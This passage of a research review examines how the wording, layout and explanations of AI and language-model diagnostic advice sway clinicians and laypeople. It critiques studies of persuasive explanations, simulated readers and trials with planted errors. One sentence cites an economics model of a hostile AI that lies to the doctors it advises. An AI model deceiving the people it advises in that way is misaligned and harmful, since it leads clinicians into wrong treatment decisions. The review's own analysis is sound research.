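| Layout | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
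| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The layout significantly affected time, workload and trust but not accuracy. This is weak evidence that layout has no effect on decisions, because the task was too easy to show one. The best and worst layouts differed by only four correct answers out of 220 diagnoses each. Even when the AI was less reliable, the doctors were right 95.5% of the time. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy and the choice of only three options may have hidden an effect. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any layout was better than no explanation.

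Doctors took longer per case when the AI was unreliable, and the difference was larger with the decision tree (107 seconds, against 79 when the AI was reliable) than with highlighted text (96 against 87). They may have used the tree to check doubtful advice more thoroughly, or they may have found a tree with a faulty branch confusing. The accuracy figures are too close together to show which.

Highlighted text was also the most popular layout, with 8 of the 22 doctors choosing it. Chu and colleagues had predicted that doctors would trust it least. Some of those who preferred it said it was the most familiar from existing AI systems, but familiarity is not evidence that a diagnosis is right.

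### Answers with citations

Some systems attach sources to their answers, including the one tested in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Dermatology physicians rated whether each source supported the system's answer before they gave their final one. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they adopted the system's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, they kept their own in 8 of 23 decisions if they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 otherwise.

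The researchers did not randomize the citations, so these figures don't show that citations caused the changes. A physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. Giving weight to a supporting source was also reasonable, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating the sources saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But in 15 decisions, physicians gave up a correct answer when the system was wrong and a source seemed to support it. These were most of the experiment's 23 harmful changes.

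## Separating the effect of wording from the effect of content

Experiments with clinicians have rarely changed the wording of advice without also changing its content. Cheng and colleagues therefore added to their human experiment a theory that defines the harm caused by wording alone, and then tried to measure that harm using language models in place of doctors. The theory is useful but its central definition needs a correction, and the simulations are weak evidence about doctors.

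### An ideal reader and an actual one

Cheng and colleagues' theory adapts a model from Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper about AI systems that may try to mislead the people they advise. In the model, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treating a patient who needs it brings a gain *G*, treating one who doesn't brings a loss *L*, and not treating has a payoff of zero. Fudenberg and Liang set the gain and the loss to 1, and their hostile AI does harm by lying about which patients need treatment. Cheng and colleagues let the payoffs vary and study what happens when the AI's information is true but badly worded.

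If the doctor gives a probability *p* that the patient needs treatment, the expected payoff from treating is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is better than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, it is 3/4, so the doctor should treat when the probability is above 75%. Medical writers used this rule long before language models existed. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write it as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which gives the same result. Many real treatments have a much lower threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, for example, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%.

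Suppose that 50 of 100 patients need a treatment. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, and treating one who doesn't loses 3. A doctor who knows only this should treat nobody, for a total payoff of zero. A model then flags 50 of the patients, 40 of whom need the treatment. An ideal reader, who gives the model's information exactly the weight it deserves, puts the probability of need at 80% for each flagged patient and treats all 50, for a total payoff of 40 − 30 = 10. An actual reader who is put off by the report's wording treats nobody and stays at zero.

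Rhetorical misalignment is the gap between these two payoffs, here 10. The value of the information is the ideal reader's payoff minus the payoff without the model. In this example, the wording eliminated all of that value for the patients.

### Wording that changes the stakes

Wording can produce this gap by changing how bad an outcome feels. Suppose the model's vivid wording makes the loss from needless treatment feel like 6 instead of 3. The threshold for treating then rises to 6/7, or about 86%. A doctor who is 80% sure would have treated before but now does not, even though the doctor's belief has not changed. At the original stakes, the expected payoff of treating was 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. It now feels like 0.8 − 1.2, or −0.4.

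Under prospect theory, wording can also change the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. In a simplified version, every loss counts double. If a text compares outcomes with leaving the patient untreated, successful treatment counts as +1 and needless treatment as −3 × 2, or −6, so the threshold for treating is 86%. If the text compares outcomes with successful treatment, success counts as 0, leaving the patient untreated as −1 × 2, and needless treatment as −4 × 2. No outcome is now a gain, so doubling the losses doesn't affect the choice, and the threshold returns to 75%. A doctor who is 80% sure that the patient needs treatment would therefore treat after reading the second text but not after reading the first.

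In this version of the model, loss aversion can make doctors more reluctant to treat but can never bring the threshold below 75%. The earwax case seems to have gone the other way, since the participant became more worried about missing a hearing loss. The model can't represent this because it gives every untreated patient a payoff of zero, which leaves out the harm of a missed diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original medical model, which gives separate values to four outcomes, depending on whether the patient has the disease and whether they are treated. The benefit of treatment is then the difference it makes to a patient with the disease. A text that makes a missed disease feel worse increases that benefit. If the benefit feels like 3 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

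Some evidence suggests that physicians' feelings about the stakes influence their decisions even when they have the numbers. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians, vignettes about a blood clot in the lung and about leukemia. The vignettes stated the benefits and harms of treatment and, in the first vignette for each disease, the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as threshold theory predicts. The researchers also asked how much participants would regret each kind of mistake. Thresholds calculated from this regret matched the decisions slightly better than thresholds calculated from the published evidence (odds ratio 1.49, interval 1.00 to 2.23), and thresholds that combined the two matched best. But the study was small, and it did not test whether wording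 changes the regret. The researchers deliberately used familiar phrasing to minimize framing effects.

### Wording that changes belief

A text can also change the doctor's estimate of the probability that a patient needs treatment. Grether's formula describes this with two exponents, α on the prior odds and β on the likelihood ratio, which both equal 1 for an ideal reader. The model in the example flags 80% of patients who need treatment and 20% of those who don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the ideal reader reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If dull wording leads a doctor to underweight the evidence, with β = 0.5, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. This is below the treatment threshold of 75%, so the doctor leaves the patient untreated.

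Dramatic wording can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose only 20% of patients need the treatment (odds of 1 to 4). The same flag should raise the doctor's estimate to 50%. If the wording doubles the weight of the evidence, so that β = 2, the odds become 16/4, or 4 to 1, and the doctor treats because they estimate the chance at 80%. The real chance is still 50%, so each treatment has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.5, or −1.

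A doctor who puts the probability at 67% and one who puts it at 80% but has a threshold of 86% both withhold the treatment. Experimenters who record only the decision can't tell whether the wording changed the doctor's probability or threshold. They also need to record the doctor's probability estimate and, ideally, a rating of how bad each mistake would be. Cheng and colleagues did not fit either formula to their results, so their experiment doesn't show whether wording changed decisions in either way.

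### What the gap leaves out

Most doctors would fall short of the ideal reader even with a neutral report, because they are busy, forget things or misjudge probabilities. Suppose a neutral report would have led the doctor in the first example to treat 30 of the 50 flagged patients. If 24 of those 30 needed treatment, the payoff is 24 − 18, or 6. The model's wording then accounts for only 6 of the 10 points between the doctor and the ideal reader, and the doctor would have lost the other 4 even with the neutral report.

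To measure the effect of wording, researchers should compare an actual reader's payoff after reading a neutral text with the same reader's payoff after reading the model's text. The comparison doesn't need an ideal reader, whose payoff would be the same for both texts because they contain the same information.

Omissions cause another problem. The theory's ideal reader has all the information the model had, even if the text left some of it out. If a doctor makes the wrong decision because the model omitted a test result, the theory counts this as rhetorical misalignment, although better wording of the remaining facts could not have helped.

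In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use an experiment's data to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would perform. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They then divide a real person's shortfall from this ideal into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

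Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 questions of one recognizable type and on 15 of the other 50. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the first type and gets 45 + 35, or 80, right. Someone who follows the AI on 70 questions can get at most 72 right, by following it on all 50 of the first type and 20 of the second, so following it too often loses 8 correct answers. If this person picks the 70 questions at random, they get 54 right on average, so poor selection loses another 18.

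This division would show whether a persuasive text makes doctors follow a model more often or only makes them worse at choosing when to follow it. Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation can't change the ideal decision, because it adds no information beyond the case and the AI's answer. That is true for a reader who already knows all the relevant medicine. But a doctor may learn something from a language model's explanation, so two explanations of the same answer can differ in usefulness as well as style.

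### Two simulated readers

Cheng and colleagues tried to measure rhetorical misalignment on their examination questions without human participants. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a full analysis of each question. Language models then split the analysis into single factual claims and rewrote them in a neutral style. The eight models from the human experiment had to present these shared facts in their own words, so their texts were supposed to differ only in language.

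One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, simulated both readers. The instructions for the "rational" reader were to apply Bayesian reasoning and weigh the recommendation by its reliability. The instructions for the "behavioral" reader listed six biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and loss aversion, and described how each distorts judgment. In a second test, the eight models chose both the facts and the wording.

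In the table, disagreement is the share of questions the two readers answered differently. The gap, in percentage points, is the share of questions only the rational reader got right minus the share only the behavioral reader got right.

| Model that wrote the text | Rational reader's accuracy, shared facts | Disagreement, shared facts | Gap, shared facts | Disagreement, own facts | Gap, own facts |
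|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 1.1% | +0.6 | 9.9% | +3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | 0.8% | −0.3 | 11.6% | +1.4 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86.2% | 2.8% | 0.0 | 12.4% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.2% | 3.3% | +0.8 | 11.3% | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 6.1% | +0.8 | 19.3% | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 14.6% | +6.4 | 18.0% | +6.4 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 76.8% | 16.0% | +5.2 | 14.1% | +3.3 |
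| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 74.9% | 8.6% | +3.0 | 16.6% | +4.1 |

With shared facts, the gap was less than one point for all five larger models. The 1.1% for GPT-5.1 amounts to about four questions, and with Gemini's texts the behavioral reader was slightly more accurate than the rational one. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B is too large to be due to chance, with about 33 questions that only the rational reader got right and 10 that only the behavioral reader got right. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can lead to different decisions, mainly when the text comes from a small model.

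The rational reader's accuracy casts doubt on this. An ideal reader with the same facts should do equally well whoever words them, but this one's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%. The small models may have dropped or garbled some of the facts, or recommended wrong answers despite them, which would mean the content was not the same. Or the wording may have influenced the rational reader too, and if so, it was not a rational benchmark.

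The behavioral reader was instructed to let the model's recommendation "heavily anchor" its decision, which could also explain the pattern. A reader with this instruction will accept more wrong recommendations even when the language is neutral, so it will differ most from the other reader when the recommendations are often wrong. The results fit this closely. The less accurate a model was in the human experiment, the more the two readers disagreed about its text with shared facts, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models.

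In the simulation's favor, the models whose texts caused more disagreement also tended to cause more harmful changes in people's decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But the models' inaccuracy alone predicts these changes almost as well, at 0.71, and no model caused more than about ten of them.

Cheng and colleagues planned to have the two readers also read a neutral restatement of the shared facts, which would have shown how much the readers disagree when the wording has no slant. This comparison could have answered some of these objections. They present it as the way to isolate the effect of wording but report no results for the neutral text. Without those results, nobody can tell how much of the 14.6% for Llama-3.1-8B is due to its wording.

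The comparison between the two versions of Tülu is also inconclusive. When the models used the same facts, the readers disagreed almost twice as often about the SFT version's texts as about the DPO version's, which matches the higher change rate among people who read the SFT version. When the models chose their own facts, the readers disagreed slightly more about the DPO version's texts.

### Neutral wording that changes the facts

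The two versions share the same facts only if the neutral rewriting changes nothing but tone, and some of the printed examples change more than that. In one original claim, a combination of signs is "pathognomonic" for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. This means that the combination occurs in no other disease and so settles the diagnosis. The neutral version uses "characteristic" instead, which means that the combination is typical of the disease but can occur in others. If a doctor gives the disease a 10% chance, a pathognomonic sign should raise it to 100%, while a sign that is, say, ten times as common with the disease as without it should raise it to 53%. The milder word may well be more accurate, but in that case the rewriting corrected a fact as well as changing the tone.

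The neutral version also changed "highly suggestive of" cystic fibrosis to "consistent with" it, which is a much weaker claim, since a cough is consistent with dozens of diseases. In another example, a patient's lack of concern "suggests denial" in the original, while the neutral version adds a possibility with "body image distortion or denial".

Other rewrites come closer to changing only the tone. One changed the description of adenovirus from "notorious" for outbreaks in places like summer camps to "known" for them in group settings. Comparing these rewrites with the others suggests a simple test. Two phrases differ in content if swapping one for the other should change a careful doctor's probability estimate.

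### The check on the simulated readers

To test whether the simulated readers behaved as intended, Cheng and colleagues reduced each of 60 examination questions to a short description and a choice between two decisions. They wrote a neutral version of each problem and six slanted versions, one meant to trigger each of the six biases. They then used a language model to judge, from the readers' stated reasoning, whether the readers had shown the targeted bias.

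| Reader | Bias found, neutral wording | Bias found, slanted wordings | Average confidence, neutral | Average confidence, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 91% | 92% to 94% | 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Rational | 87% | 69% to 86% | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

A reader that responds to wording as people do should show far more bias after a slanted text than after a neutral one. The behavioral reader's rate of bias rose by only one to three points, or at most about two problems in 60. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the two readers differed more under the slanted wordings than under the neutral one, but this was mostly because the rational reader showed less bias when the text was slanted. Perhaps the slant was obvious enough that a model told to reason carefully could resist it.

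The 87% for the rational reader under neutral wording is also hard to believe. In the main simulation, a language model also did the labelling, and it found anchoring in 1.6% of the rational reader's answers and loss aversion in none. The labels evidently depend heavily on the task or on what the labelling model is used to detect. The check would have been more convincing if it had counted how often each reader changed its decision between the neutral and slanted versions of a problem, but the paper does not report this.

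In the main simulation, the behavioral reader was labeled as showing anchoring in 94.0% of cases and loss aversion in only 11.0%, although loss aversion was the part of its instructions that dealt with framing. The simulation therefore mainly tests how strongly a model follows a recommendation when instructed to.

### How well simulated readers predict people

Cheng and colleagues write that they did not aim to reproduce human decisions, and that simulations should be used for screening, not as a replacement for studies with people. Even for screening, the simulated reader must respond to roughly the same texts as a doctor would.

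*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which language models reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that simulations sometimes predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its strength wrong.

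Simulations of survey respondents by language models often greatly overestimate the effect of framing. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares people's reactions to news-style messages on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus with those of simulated respondents. The messages shifted people's opinions on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted those of respondents simulated by one model, Qwen, by 0.64. The simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.85 across topics, so this simulation could have been used to identify the more influential messages but not to estimate the size of their effects. A more elaborate way of describing the respondents to the model reduced the simulated shift to between 0.39 and 0.48.

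The lung cancer problem gives a similar result for simulated doctors. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, had language models answer as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties and levels of experience. According to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025), GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers under the survival wording and 12% under the mortality wording. This 63-percentage-point difference is larger than the 34-point difference found among real physicians in earlier research. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect.

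Newer models vary just as widely. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems like the disease problem, each with a safe and a risky option. The models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. When students had read little or nothing more about the options, the difference in their decisions was about 19 points, but they saw the two wordings with different topics and always in the same order.

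The framing effect usually shrank when a model could read more about the two options before choosing. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 62 points to 4 after four short items of information, but for GPT-4o-mini it grew from 60 to 66. Most of the added information counted against the risky option, so it may have changed choices without weakening the influence of the wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a comparison of 20 models in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Likewise, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that models with stronger reasoning make choices closer to the theoretically best ones than to the ones people make. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a doctor could therefore find a large effect of wording or none, depending on the model.

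The instructions matter as much as the choice of model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the disease problem to the model gpt-oss-120B. When the instructions didn't mention psychology, the model's answers to the two wordings differed by 2 percentage points. The difference rose to 62 points when the instructions named the experiment, and reversed to −32 when they also described the model as skeptical and independent-minded. An invented problem with the same structure produced a larger effect (79 points) than the famous one, so the model was doing more than repeating a memorized result. It may have been simulating what it had learned about how people respond in such experiments. The instructions for Cheng and colleagues' behavioral reader explicitly mention framing effects and loss aversion, so that reader may do the same.

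Simulated readers can also miss a strong effect of wording. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used results from 50 people, not clinicians, who saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Across five subjects, people relied on answers that began with strong certainty 83% to 90% of the time, on moderately certain ones 50% to 60% of the time, and on uncertain ones 6% to 15% of the time. The model Phi-3.5 relied on answers about college mathematics 95% of the time when they sounded certain and still 83% of the time when they sounded uncertain. Qwen 7B almost never relied on these answers. The most accurate model that Wang and Hu tested still misestimated people's reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

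The largest medical comparison of simulated and real users is also discouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to identify what was wrong in everyday medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek, most of them with the help of a language model. They then repeated the experiment with simulated users. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but fewer than 34.5% of real users with the same models did. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated users were either always right or always wrong about the care needed, so their answers had almost none of the variety of real people's.

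The simulation did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing care, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The real users were members of the public who had to decide what to tell the model, which is harder than reading a finished analysis. Simulated doctors reading such an analysis might therefore match real doctors somewhat more closely, but nobody seems to have shown this.

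### An experiment that would isolate wording

To measure the effect of wording alone, we still need studies in which doctors read the same content in different words. Marusich and colleagues ran a similar experiment, giving people AI predictions either alone or with explanations that varied in persuasiveness. People who saw explanations relied on the predictions more but were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling right ones from wrong ones. But the explanations added reasons as well as persuasive wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

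An experiment with doctors could start from a fixed list of claims for each vignette, including the recommended answer and any probabilities as numbers. Writers would turn each list into a plain text and a slanted one, which might stress what the doctor could miss. Doctors outside the experiment would then read each text and list the facts, recommendation and probabilities it contains. If their lists for the two versions differed, as they would have for "pathognomonic" and "characteristic", the researchers would rewrite or discard the pair.

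Each case should appear in both wordings, as in the mirrored problems that Chandramouli and Gernand used. Each wording should also have several paraphrases, because an effect that appears with only one sentence may be peculiar to that sentence. For two of the models in their study, framing stopped mattering much after a certain amount of information, and that amount depended on which versions of the problems they counted.

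The experiment would have a two-stage design, and each doctor would read one randomly chosen version of the recommendation, so that any difference between the groups would come from the wording. The recommendation should be wrong in some cases, because wording that makes doctors follow advice looks helpful when the advice is always right. Researchers would ask each doctor for a decision, the probability of one fixed diagnosis, and ratings of how bad it would be to treat needlessly or to miss the disease. A change in the probability would suggest that the wording affected how doctors updated their beliefs, which Grether's formula describes, while a change in the ratings would suggest that it affected their threshold for treatment.

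Such an experiment would need about 750 answers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful change rate from 3% to 6% of trials. For two wordings, that means 300 doctors with five cases each. This is feasible, since Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 247 physicians in about seven weeks for their sepsis experiment. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 answers per wording. Belief shifts are easier to detect because every answer contributes to the average, not only the few that change. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, 750 answers per wording would be enough to detect an average difference of about 3 points.

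## Explanations that argue for a wrong answer, and whether expertise protects

Language models usually explain wrong diagnoses as fluently as right ones, so a reader who takes the explanation as evidence may become more confident in a mistake. Faulty reasons for a right answer seem to do less harm. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors as when it did not. Most experiments on bad advice give readers a wrong answer, either alone or with an explanation that supports it. The results of these experiments conflict on whether medical knowledge protects the reader.

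### Students who had little to check against

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam to 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but not begun their main clinical placements. The researchers randomly split the students into three groups of 37, which read no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. In *Study*, a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) describes the correct and misleading explanations as similar in length and format. The misleading ones often used true statements to support a false conclusion.

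| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that fell on the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The misleading explanations cut accuracy by more than half, while the correct ones made no significant difference. Both kinds raised confidence by about half a point. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

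Students without explanations seem to have been guessing. If the questions had five options, as licensing questions usually do, guessing would produce 20% correct answers and put a quarter of the errors on each wrong option, which is almost exactly what happened. These students had very little knowledge to check an explanation against.

The result for correct explanations is harder to understand, because students who read them scored only 23%. Students who read misleading explanations chose the promoted option in about 64% of all their answers (70% of the 91% they got wrong), compared with about 20% for students who read nothing. If the correct explanations had been equally persuasive, they should have raised scores above 60%. The two kinds of explanation probably differed in more than accuracy. For example, the misleading ones may have pointed more plainly to a single option.

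Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The evidence of harm is strong, but the comparison with the benefit is weaker because it depends on both kinds of explanation being equally clear about the answer. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where models wrote analyses without instructions to mislead, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about five to one. Teng and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations were either entirely right or entirely wrong, which may exaggerate the effect of ordinary AI errors.

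In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners who receive fluent, ready-made answers may develop shallower knowledge. That could explain why students learn little from correct explanations, but not why they failed to choose an option that the text had just supported. Ong and colleagues also compare the trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI tools under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who made more use of the tools later reported knowing more about AI, and those who reported knowing more tended to score higher for critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether students could reject a wrong diagnosis, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

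A smaller piece of evidence supports the same conclusion as Teng and colleagues' trial. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that students who had not yet started clinical placements benefited most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem able to tell reliably whether the AI's influence was helping or harming them.

### Laypeople judging moles

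*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, is the largest comparison of people with and without medical training. In one experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph once with an AI's help and once without it. The AI misdiagnosed two of the 12.

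The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's diagnosis in one of four ways: with only a confidence score, with a heatmap, with photographs of similar cases, or with a written explanation. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with a confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Diagnosis with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
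| Diagnosis with similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Diagnosis with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Xu gives the 13-point gain and the 21-point loss in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Both figures combine the effects of the diagnosis and its explanation, but most of the effect came from the diagnosis. Compared with the diagnosis and score alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. The additional loss was only just significant (p = 0.035).

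Every form of help that increased the gain also increased the loss. This would happen if a more convincing display made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Participants were also bad at noticing poor explanations. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, participants still gained 11.7 points more from text than from a heatmap.

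Because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, the written explanations improved overall accuracy by 7.7 points, the most of any format. If the gains and losses stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would do better than the diagnosis alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Written explanations can therefore improve average accuracy even though they make each of the AI's mistakes more damaging.

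An image-recognition model diagnosed each photograph, and the researchers then gave its diagnosis to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. They instructed GPT-4V to explain the reason for the diagnosis briefly and to list only criteria it was certain of. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V was therefore justifying another model's mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

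These justifications usually described features that were in the photograph. In one case, the AI classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, noting that one half did not match the other. This is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but it also occurs in irregular moles. A layperson could see in the photograph that the halves differed and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues similarly found that, with chest X-rays, wrong suggestions misled people most when the explanation was relatively accurate.

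### Doctors who had few correct answers to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. Each looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The photographs mainly showed four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare cancer of the skin's immune cells, with 30 others mixed in. The AI's diagnosis was wrong for about 2.5 of every 12 photographs.

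Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, no form of help significantly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the errors.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The primary care physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by 21 points, as laypeople's did. About 38 of these physicians saw written explanations, and together they received roughly 95 wrong suggestions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have diagnosed only about 11 of them correctly unaided. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dermatology physicians gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI system wrongly disagreed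 with. At that rate, the primary care physicians would have lost about four correct diagnoses, lowering their accuracy by 4 points, which would be hard to detect.

Accuracy also misses most of the ways a wrong suggestion could have influenced these physicians. Nearly nine in ten of their unaided diagnoses were wrong, and a physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy figure. To show that physicians resisted the AI, the researchers would need to compare how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnoses with how often physicians without AI made the same mistakes.

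Written explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the AI's diagnosis and confidence score alone. Accuracy improved by 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points without them, but the difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from 20.7 points worse with explanations to 4.4 points better). The explanations did seem to help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the advantage over other forms of help remained when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, written explanations had the opposite effect on confidence when the AI was wrong.

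Because the two groups had different tasks, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task. They called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on photographs the AI had diagnosed correctly. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

This is a fairer comparison, but the measure counts some errors from lack of skill as deference. In the mole experiment, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it, because there were only two options. But a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis of a rash and typed a different wrong one would still count as deferential. Students know less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential even if they were equally willing to disagree with the AI. The same problem affects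 the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate without help.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Doctors who would otherwise have given more correct answers did worse when their advice was wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a trial with physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources.

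Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

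The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages include the three vignettes without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, their scores differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, they lowered their scores on the flawed cases by about 40 points. This estimate is rough because a physician who noticed one error might also have distrusted the correct recommendations.

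The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from flawed advice. For example, if physicians working alone would have scored 78%, correct recommendations added about 7 points and flawed ones took away about 5. Teng and colleagues' trial included a group without explanations, so it provides clearer evidence that bad advice can be worse than none.

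Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object in a reply that wrong information from any source, including a textbook or a colleague, can make a doctor's diagnosis worse. The trial did not compare ChatGPT with either of those sources. Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment gives the objection some support, because doses chosen by other doctors shifted prescriptions nearly as much as an AI's doses did.

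The reply is a good objection to calling the effect automation bias, but the trial is still just as relevant to patients. These physicians knew that language models make mistakes, had recently trained to look for them and were free to ignore the advice, yet they still did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that expects doctors to catch a model's errors needs to know this, whether or not a mistaken colleague would have misled them just as much. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a nudge meant to make physicians more careful.

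To test whether the source matters, researchers could give doctors the same wrong recommendation and tell some that it came from a language model and others that it came from a colleague. They could also remove the explanation for half of each group, because Qazi and colleagues' trial can't separate the influence of ChatGPT's wrong conclusions from that of the reasons given for them.

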